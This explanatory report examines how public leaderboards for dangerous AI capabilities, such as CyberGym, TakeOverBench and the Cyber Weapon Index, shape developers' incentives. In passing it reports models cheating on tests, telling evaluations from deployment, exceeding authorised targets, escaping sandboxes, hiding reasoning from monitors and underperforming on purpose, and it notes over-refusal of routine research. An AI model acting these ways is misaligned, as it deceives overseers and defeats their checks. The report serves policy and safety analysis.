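# Incentive effects of public leaderboards for dangerous AI capabilities

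## What dangerous-capability leaderboards measure and who reads them

A dangerous-capability leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by a skill that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. University researchers, security companies and campaign groups publish these rankings for reasons ranging from warning the public to selling software. Whether publishing them does more good than harm is an open question. The rankings give governments and defenders information they might not get otherwise, but they also give AI developers something to compete for and sometimes a motive to keep quiet about what their models can do.

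One example is CyberGym, a ranking from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Testers give an AI system the source code of a real program with a known security flaw, plus a short description of the flaw. The system has to build an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. The score is the percentage of tasks the system solves, out of 1,507 drawn from 188 software projects. *CyberGym*, the paper that introduced the test in June 2025, reported that the best systems solved about 20%. By May 2026, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, Microsoft's MDASH was first with 88.45%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview second with 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 third with 81.8%. Three months later, the security company TrendAI announced in *Ranked First on CyberGym* that its system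 had reached 97%. The companies report these scores themselves, and GeekWire noted in May that no independent party had verified the scores listed then.

### Terms

A dangerous capability is a skill of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted on its own. Whether a model has such a skill is separate from whether it behaves as its makers intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of an obedient model that is still dangerous because it helps a malicious user.

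A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A leaderboard is a public, regularly updated list that ranks named models by benchmark score. For example, CyberGym's tasks are a benchmark, and the web page that ranks models on those tasks, with company names, is a leaderboard. The difference matters because a developer or government can run a benchmark without publishing a ranking.

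MDASH is a large harness, meaning software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. It coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents across several models. Harnesses have a big effect on scores. The cloud security company Wiz ranks pairs of models and harnesses on 257 offensive security challenges in its *Cyber Model Arena*, where Claude Opus 4.6 takes first, twelfth and nineteenth place. It scores 47.6% in the harness Claude Code, 36.8% in OpenCode and 26.2% in Gemini CLI, so anyone quoting the model's score needs to name the harness.

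Choosing a good harness is one part of elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. Another is allowing several attempts. Wiz, for example, runs every challenge three times and keeps the best result. Testers may also switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse, as in the main experiments of *ExploitGym*, a test of whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability, and adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Testers may thus have reason to withhold the details readers need to judge a score.

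Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model persistent and irreversible. A company can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

### Three skills and how testers measure them

Attacking computer systems is the dangerous capability with the most public rankings. CyberGym tests part of this skill. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, from the security firm depthfirst, points out that the setting most companies report gives the system a description of a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed, so the score is little evidence of its ability to find new ones. Other testers build whole simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from AISI,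 describes two: a corporate network on which a full attack takes 32 steps, and an industrial control system on which it takes seven.

The usual test of hazardous biological knowledge is an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. Fifty-seven expert virologists helped write it, aiming to test practical knowledge that is hard to find with a search engine. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access and questions only from their own areas. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, several models now outperform most expert virologists. This dual-use knowledge would help a vaccine laboratory as well as a weapons maker. A high score is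 evidence that a model can supply one ingredient of a weapons project, but it falls well short of showing that the model could guide a novice through the whole project.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. *SAD*, the Situational Awareness Dataset, measures it with more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. The questions test, among other things, whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour and tell a test from real use. Situational awareness does no direct harm, and *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, which presented an early version of the dataset, acknowledges that it can make a model more helpful. But a model that knows it is being tested could behave differently than it would in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,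 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A high score for situational awareness is therefore a reason to trust the same model's low scores for hacking or virology slightly less.

### Rankings of danger and rankings of protection

All the rankings discussed so far measure capability, so a high place means more skill at something dangerous. Some have names that make this plain, such as Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*. On a safeguard ranking, a high place means that the model better resists misuse or behaves better. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, for example, are safeguard rankings that compare models by how well they withstand attack.

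A model's rank on a skills leaderboard is a poor guide to its rank on a risk leaderboard. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, runs a dashboard with separate leaderboards for text skills, vision skills and risk. The first two cover general skills such as coding and puzzle-solving. The Risk Index averages six tests of behaviour, including whether a model answers hazardous virology questions, gives way to attempts to bypass its safeguards, or lies under pressure. In late 2025, the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on both text and vision but came ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5 was second on average for skills and safest on risk, scoring 33.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 where lower is safer.

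Readers can easily mistake the direction of these scales. A low Risk Index is good news on that dashboard. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which comes from a different public tracker, reports alarming record highs for recent models on indices of the same name. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes a "Bio Capabilities Index" on the same site as results for how well models' biological safeguards work. This arrangement has some merit because the risk from a model available only through its maker's service depends on both its capabilities and its safeguards.

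### The same score as warning and as advertisement

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company cited CyberGym as supporting evidence and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Five weeks later, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) cited the same test, announced a first-place ranking in its headline, and told readers how to sign up for a private preview of the product.

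A regulator and a customer could read either announcement in opposite ways. Microsoft reached its score with generally available models, which a buyer will take as a sign of good engineering. A regulator might notice instead that a system built from models already on sale outscored one that its maker considered too dangerous to release. That comparison needs some care, because Anthropic's case rested mainly on the thousands of previously unknown flaws that Mythos Preview found, and CyberGym doesn't test for those. Anthropic's announcement also had a commercial side, since the page that carries the warning lists what participating organisations will pay for the model once their free credits run out.

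### Who reads the rankings

Developers are often the first to see the results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Training teams can also use such results to find where their model is weak. Rivals get a free estimate of how far behind they are and some proof that the skill is attainable. TrendAI's announcement, for example, examines how Microsoft and Wiz divide the work among different models and concludes that the engineering around a model matters more than the model.

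Corporate security teams can use a table such as Wiz's, which includes average running times, to decide what to buy. Governments have to decide whether a model needs restrictions, and they do not always want the results made public. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. In Europe, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) publicly sorts benchmark results by the risk categories relevant to the EU AI Act's code of practice. Readers can inspect the sources behind each score and change its assumptions.

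Defenders, the people who patch software or watch for outbreaks, care most about how long they have to prepare. AISI uses "preparation time" for the gap between when the best closed models can do something and when open-weight models can. Attackers can read the same leaderboards, and could use a capability ranking to pick a model or a harness and a safeguard ranking to find the models least likely to refuse.

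### TakeOverBench

Most of the rankings above come from organisations that build, sell or test AI systems, but TakeOverBench comes from two groups that want to slow AI down or warn people about where it is going. The Existential Risk Observatory works to inform public debate about threats to human survival, and PauseAI campaigns for a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) announced the site on January 22, 2026.

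The site runs no tests of its own. Its makers started from a list of nine dangerous capabilities in a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, looked for the best public benchmark for each, and collected the top scores. They then linked the capabilities to four scenarios in which AI takes control from humans: through weapons of mass destruction, through persuasion, through self-improvement, and through collusion among AI systems in powerful positions. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* showed these figures in spring 2026:

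| Capability | Benchmark | Top score | Top model | Months without update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capabilities Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Situational awareness | SAD (small version) | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
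| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5 | 7 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, in the PiEvolve harness | 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |

Deception, the remaining capability on the 2023 list, has no benchmark on the site. Three of the nine tests had gone 13 months without an update. One of them is RepliBench, which tests a model's ability to spread copies of itself. The site's makers complained at the launch that nobody had run it for almost a year. For situational awareness, they used only a small part of SAD, partly because the full test costs too much to run and partly because, as TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* explains, no leaderboard had results for recent models. The cyber figure dates from September 2025, well before Mythos Preview.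 Stale entries are a problem for a site meant to raise the alarm, since they will tend to make the danger look smaller than it is.

The percentages also depend on what counts as 100%. The last row of the table uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. At launch the site counted eight hours as 100%. According to the discussion under *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, a commenter objected that METR treated about 40 hours as a first guess at a warning level, and the site's makers changed the scale within a week or so. A model that scores 12% on the new scale, which corresponds to a little under five hours, would have scored about 60% on the old one.

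The makers openly acknowledge that nobody knows what score on any of these tests would indicate that a takeover is possible, or whether benchmarks could reliably detect when AI reaches that point.

Another commenter asked what would stop less cautious companies from "benchmaxxing" the site, or training their models to score well on it. The project replied under *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that companies have little commercial reason to build skill at something like bioweapons and already chase the benchmarks with economic value. It added that the site only collects existing scores and that public awareness was worth some risk. The point about bioweapons is plausible, but the commercial argument is weaker for hacking, because Microsoft and TrendAI were soon advertising first place on a hacking test.

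One worry is that rankings encourage developers to train or engineer for the ranked skill, which is a problem when getting better at that skill makes a model more dangerous. A second worry is that rankings encourage concealment. A developer that expects a high score to attract regulators may test less thoroughly or publish less. It may also fear its competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) argues that a danger warning reaches them as well as defenders. Optimisation raises published scores and concealment lowers them, so an outsider who sees only the rank cannot easily tell how much each has affected it.

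## How a score can rise, and when that makes a model more dangerous

A model can rise in a capability ranking in at least five ways, which differ greatly in how much danger they add. Its training data may include the test's answers. Its developer may have tested many variants and published only the best result, or built a better harness. The model may refuse fewer tasks, or it may have become better at the skill being tested.

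Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual account of what goes wrong when people compete over a number. In Goodhart's own version, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". On most benchmarks the result is wasted effort, because developers work on the score instead of on anything useful. On a hacking test, gaming makes the score misleading, but raising it legitimately means making the model better at hacking.

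### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Hacking tests are especially prone to it because many of them reuse problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which players prove they have solved a problem by finding a hidden string of text. Contestants often publish their solutions, and developers may collect these when they gather training data from the web.

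In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five contests that were still running, so nobody had yet published the solutions. The agents solved 6.3% of the live problems and 14.4% of those in a public collection from past contests. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since the live problems could have been harder and the models were already old. When Lee and colleagues told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about the specific problems, the average score on the public collection fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This suggests that contamination had raised the scores, although a model can't reliably ignore what it knows, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge.

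A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test, which inflates the score in the same way. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score of 22 models on 23 problems from the hacking test Cybench fell from 41.5% to 26.1% once solutions that involved cheating were discounted.

Some evidence suggests that earlier exposure in training data does not always raise scores. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests AI systems on the stages of an authorised break-in, compared tasks based on flaws made public before a model's training data ended with tasks based on later or undisclosed flaws. The models did not do consistently better on the older flaws. Reading that a flaw exists probably helps a model much less than reading the solution to a test problem, so contamination in one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

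When a score rises only because the model has memorised answers, the model is hardly more dangerous, since those answers won't help with a different program or network, but readers will overestimate the danger. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The models may also have outgrown the benchmark, and the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. New tasks would help, but they are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each in a market where governments also bid.

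It can also be hard to tell whether a model has memorised answers or learned skills. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes how Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gained 13.1 percentage points across three standard hacking tests after training on 6,188 published solutions from 543 contests. If the solutions covered some of the test problems, part of that gain is memorisation. But contestants also explain how they reasoned and where they went wrong, and a model can learn skills from those explanations. The survey calls for standard ways of keeping training problems and test problems apart. Without them, the gain could be a measurement error or a real increase in danger.

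### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer usually finishes training with several slightly different variants of a model. If it tests all of them and publishes only the highest score, luck will push that score up.

Suppose ten variants are equally skilled and their scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each variant has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 2 points above the average, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 82%. The expected best score among N variants is μ + c × σ, where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and c grows slowly with N, from 0.56 for two variants to 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The developer can therefore expect to publish a score about 1.1 points too high with two variants, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with 27.

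That gain would disappear in a retest on fresh tasks. If the variants differ in skill, some of it would remain. For example, if skill accounted for half of the variance in scores, about half of the 3.1 points would remain.

The figure of 27 comes from Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Chatbot Arena is a general leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. To see how much repeated entries could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

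LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still gains four places from the noise.

LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates that a developer gains around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote. It also said that any developer may test several variants,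 and that if a developer tested more than ten in parallel, it would in future mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

New votes are a good remedy for Chatbot Arena, but most tests of dangerous skills use a fixed set of tasks, and a company may report its own score only once. For these tests, the number of tasks matters most. If a system solves about 88% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and successes on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score due to chance is at most 0.8 points. The best of ten equally skilled variants would then gain at most 1.3 points on average, far too little to explain the five-point lead that Microsoft's system had over Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Cybench has only 40 tasks, and at a score of around 50%, the same calculation allows a gain of up to 12 points.

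Releasing a variant that scored higher by luck, rather than an equally skilled one that scored lower, doesn't change the danger. Readers will think the model is somewhat better than it is, and they may believe it leads a rival when it doesn't.

Private testing can have a more lasting effect if the developer learns from it. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena, and its win rate on a similar test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. Unlike a lucky score, a comparable gain on a hacking test could make a model more dangerous, because a model that had improved only at the tested kind of attack could still carry it out.

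### A better harness

Wiz's results showed that a harness can change a model's score substantially without retraining. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), such shifts are routinely larger than the two- to four-point differences researchers report as meaningful progress. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites work showing that the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model and can reverse a ranking.

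The Cyber Weapon Index, from the US consulting firm Booz Allen, tries to avoid this problem by giving the models no harness. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published in September, nine American and nine Chinese models each controlled a computer directly and tried to break into a test network. One component of the index measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets through an intrusion, both with and without a login to start from. The index is the average of the two, and a selection from the table shows how it works:

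| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

The averages are right to within a point. They also put Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 level, although Muse Spark 1.1 is much better at intrusion and Kimi K3 is much better at finding flaws. Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored near the maximum on a deliberately planted flaw, which is hard to reconcile with eight of the 18 models having a flaw-finding score of 0.

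Booz Allen also paired Claude Sonnet with a harness and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identified the model as Claude Sonnet 5, in 15th place, and said the harness had closed a 67-point gap. The evidence for that is thin, because Booz Allen gives no score for the model with its harness, and its statement that simple software closed the gap for weaker models is about taking over a network. If the harness had raised Sonnet's intrusion score to 86 and left its flaw-finding score at 0, the model's index would have been 43, enough for fourth place but still well behind Mythos.

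Sanabria (2026) noted in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that a second model, GPT-6 Astra, achieved full marks for intrusion less than a week after Mythos. Booz Allen's October 28 update covers 30 models and now ranks Claude Opus 5 first. Booz Allen still tests models without a harness, despite the warning in the September report that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk".

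Booz Allen has a commercial interest in that risk. Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product meant to counter autonomous attackers. The firm scored the models from network logs rather than the models' own accounts, which makes the scores more credible. The index's forecasts and recommendations warrant more caution than its scores. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified Booz Allen's claim that its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%.

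A better harness makes the combined system more capable, so this route can add real danger, depending on who can get the harness. If it is cheap and easy to build, attackers may already have had something like it, in which case the higher score reflects a danger that existed before the test. If a company offers it only to approved customers, the danger to the public grows by less than the score does. A harness can also restrict a model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task was more than 100 times lower with the harness and instructions OpenAI uses in its products than in its research set-up.

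Goodhart's law only partly applies to this route. The score is still a fair measure of the model and harness together, but it becomes a poor measure of the model alone, and many leaderboards list only the model's name.

### Fewer refusals

A model that refuses a task fails it, so a developer can raise the model's score by training it to refuse less, without teaching it anything new about hacking.

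BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) shows how a ranking's rules can affect whether a higher score reflects a more dangerous model. It gives AI agents 100 practice websites and web services that contain security flaws. Each task has four stages, and a model must prove that it completed all four to solve it. The number of stages completed breaks ties. Every model uses the same harness and the tasks are private, which makes it much harder to raise a score through contamination or clever engineering. On November 25, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 tasks solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. With only 100 tasks, chance alone could easily reverse that order.

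BB Arena tested 31 configurations, each consisting of a model at a particular effort setting, but ranked only 20. It left the other 11 unranked because safety refusals stopped each of them in more than 10 of the 100 tasks. Without this rule, a skilled model that refused half the tasks would rank near the bottom, and readers might conclude that it was harmless. BB Arena also lists refusals separately, so the unranked configurations still appear on the site.

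A model that refuses more than ten tasks gets no place in the ranking, and one that refuses ten or fewer gets a place but earns nothing from the tasks it refuses. A developer that wants a place therefore has a reason to bring refusals down to ten and a further reason to bring them down to zero. Of the 20 ranked configurations, 19 had no refusals and the other had one, so the ranking compares skill only among models that were willing to attack. The table doesn't show whether any developer has loosened its safeguards to get in.

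A developer can qualify more safely by relaxing its safeguards only for an approved tester, which shows what its model can do without making the public version more permissive. BB Arena's chart has a label for "verified cyber access", which presumably refers to this arrangement. Booz Allen instead marks models that refused to carry out attacks without special permission, and notes that they may still help to find flaws. Grok 4.7 was one of the models that refused in Booz Allen's test, but it came fourth on BB Arena with no refusals. The tasks and the terms of access differ between the two tests, so neither result is a fixed property of the model. Booz Allen also found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that its cybersecurity version carried out.

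A refusal is not always a sign of good judgement. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biology tasks that included routine research and concealed threats. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed threats, and many of the systems refused routine work at least as often as threats. A developer could remove many of the routine refusals and help legitimate researchers with little loss of safety. It could also remove refusals indiscriminately, and a skills test would reward both changes equally. Even the routine tasks carry some risk, because some of the research also has harmful uses.

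When a developer makes a public model less likely to refuse, the model becomes more dangerous even though its skills are unchanged, because more people can use whatever dangerous skills it has. The added danger is smaller for open-weight models, because people who download them can train the refusals away. Fewer refusals also make the score a more accurate measure of skill, contrary to what Goodhart's law would suggest. But readers can no longer tell how well the model's safeguards work unless the publisher reports the number of refusals beside the score. Even then, the number won't reveal whether a model performs badly on purpose without refusing.

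### More real skill

In the remaining case, the score rises because the model has become better at what the test measures. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisits a set of capture-the-flag problems from an earlier study at RAND, a US research organisation. In that study, people using language models from 2025 gained no statistically significant advantage from them and almost never solved the harder problems. When the RAND researchers gave the same problems to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. The harness had changed along with the model, so not all of the improvement is due to the model, but that distinction would not matter to an attacker.

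A test that is new to a model gives stronger evidence, because the model is less likely to have seen the answers. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

When a score rises in this way, it is still a good measure and an accurate warning, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply. The standard defences against gaming, which are private tasks, retests and a shared harness, make a ranking more informative, but they also close off the ways to climb that add little or no danger. A developer that still wants to climb has to make its model better at carrying out attacks, or more willing to do so. For example, BB Arena's site advertises practice labs for training AI alongside its ranking. A customer that trained a model in those labs could well improve its performance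 on the kind of task BB Arena ranks, without ever seeing the private tasks.

Even a real gain on a test doesn't translate directly into harm. Sanabria points out that the Cyber Weapon Index omits the cost of each attack, and assumes that no defenders were trying to stop the models. Booz Allen does describe its network as defended, and the network had sensors to detect intruders, but the company's account of its method doesn't mention people responding to the attacks.

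BB Arena does publish costs. Claude Opus 5 cost $41.97 per solved task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved one task fewer at $1.59 each, about a twenty-sixth of the price. A cheap open-weight model in third place may well be more useful than the leader to a criminal with a small budget.

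## Which dangerous skills developers have reason to compete on

A leaderboard is most likely to change what developers do when a high rank earns them money or prestige, and when the skill would have improved more slowly without the leaderboard. Hacking, hazardous biology and situational awareness differ a lot in both respects. A leaderboard can also do harm indirectly by drawing effort away from unscored work, and economists have a standard model of this effect.

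### Rewarding one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

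In a simple version of the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. If the measure is free of error, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is what it gains from a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and d is the unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 2.5. If d is 1, the best bonus is −5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful in itself. When work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the best bonus is higher than 10.

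Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. Suppose careless work would make the job worthless, and the contractor would do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The homeowner then does best to pay a fixed price, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all the effort into speed.

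An AI developer has a similar choice between a ranked skill, such as hacking, and safety work. Suppose it has 100 researchers and values a given percentage increase in staff equally for either area. It would assign 50 to each. If a new ranking makes a percentage increase in hacking staff worth 1.5 times as much, the best split becomes 60 on hacking and 40 on safety. Safety loses a fifth of its staff even though the developer values it as much as before.

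Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits AI imperfectly because the employer in it sets the bonus to serve its own interests, whereas the rewards for a high rank come from customers, investors and journalists, who may not be the ones harmed when safety is neglected. For a dangerous skill, the public's B₁ could be negative, which would call for a penalty on high scores. But a penalty works badly on anyone who can freely lower the measured output, and a developer can do that by testing its model less thoroughly.

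Some safety work is measured too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, has a table of alignment scores as well as one of cybersecurity scores. In one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But buyers can't easily use the alignment table to compare companies, because only one of its six rows includes a competitor's score, while three of the five cybersecurity rows do. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and reported this in the text but not in the tables. The multitask model would predict a decline in something that buyers can't compare. OpenAI's explanation is different: Astra has more control over its written reasoning and needs fewer written steps.

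Skill and safety can also improve together. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the new model was better at finding bugs and less likely to break out of closed test environments.

Developers can limit the diversion of effort by giving hard-to-measure tasks to separate people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw those people away. A dedicated safety team separates the work in this way, although executives still decide how many researchers and how much computing power it gets. Fixed rules can also take the place of incentives. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests.

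### Hacking skill has paying customers

Companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, so a developer can sell hacking skill openly. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". It offered the model to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

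Later that month OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, also for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* gave the model's CyberGym score as 85.6%, the highest the company had measured from a single model. Microsoft's multi-model MDASH had already scored higher. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* reproduced a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "state of the art performance on CyberGym" without limiting the claim to single models.

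Customers want models to be skilled and to refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, which included bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a system. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason, unrelated to rankings, to reduce refusals, and it limited the change to a restricted product.

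Smaller companies advertise their ranks even more directly. Alias Robotics' *Benchmarking*, a sales page aimed at government and corporate security teams, lists the company's alias3 model first on Cybench with 85%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 82%. Each model had three attempts. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the lead is about one task.

TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* uses the same test to measure danger, although its top score of 55% isn't directly comparable with 85%, partly because of the repeated attempts. Alias Robotics was therefore presenting a high score on a danger test as a reason to buy. This is the clearest sign among these cases that a capability ranking can reward dangerous capabilities.

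Alias Robotics also provides some direct evidence of training for a test. On the forensics part of Locked Shields, an international cyber-defence exercise, its alias2-mini model scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.1%. The company writes that it will test and train its next models on the same simulated network. Forensics is a defensive skill, so this may well be good for security, but a company could do the same with an offensive test.

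Other companies sell tools for improving leaderboard results. BB Arena advertises its training labs at the top of its leaderboard page, so it can profit from developers' desire to rank well. It doesn't name its training customers, and the ranking doesn't show whether any listed model trained on its labs. Hack The Box's *Continuous AI evaluations* advertises one product that lets customers compare their AI agents on leaderboards, use the detailed logs for further training, and show the resulting high scores to buyers. Its examples are mostly defensive, such as agents that hunt for malware.

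Although customers mostly buy these systems for defence, most of the tests measure skill at attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, only one of which was explicitly about defence. In the multitask model's terms, a developer that wants to show progress in security gets more credit for building an exploit than for writing a rule that detects one.

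The largest developers now treat cyber scores as a normal part of a product launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section on cybersecurity capabilities after those on professional documents, computer use and code. Rojas reports that OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its most capable model yet for cyber, citing a 22-point gain on an internal exploit test, and that it tightened its safeguards because of that gain. The habit extends beyond American companies with closed models. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that developers of both closed and open models often report scores above 80% on tests such as Cybench and CyberGym.

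Nobody knows how much a top rank adds to sales. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the company behind Chatbot Arena was earning an annualised $100 million from paid evaluations. Developers evidently value these evaluations, but they may be paying to find their models' weaknesses rather than for publicity. Hacking skill would also improve without any cyber ranking, because it depends heavily on programming and on carrying out long tasks at a computer, and developers improve both for other customers.

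### Biology skill sells, but hazardous knowledge has few lawful buyers

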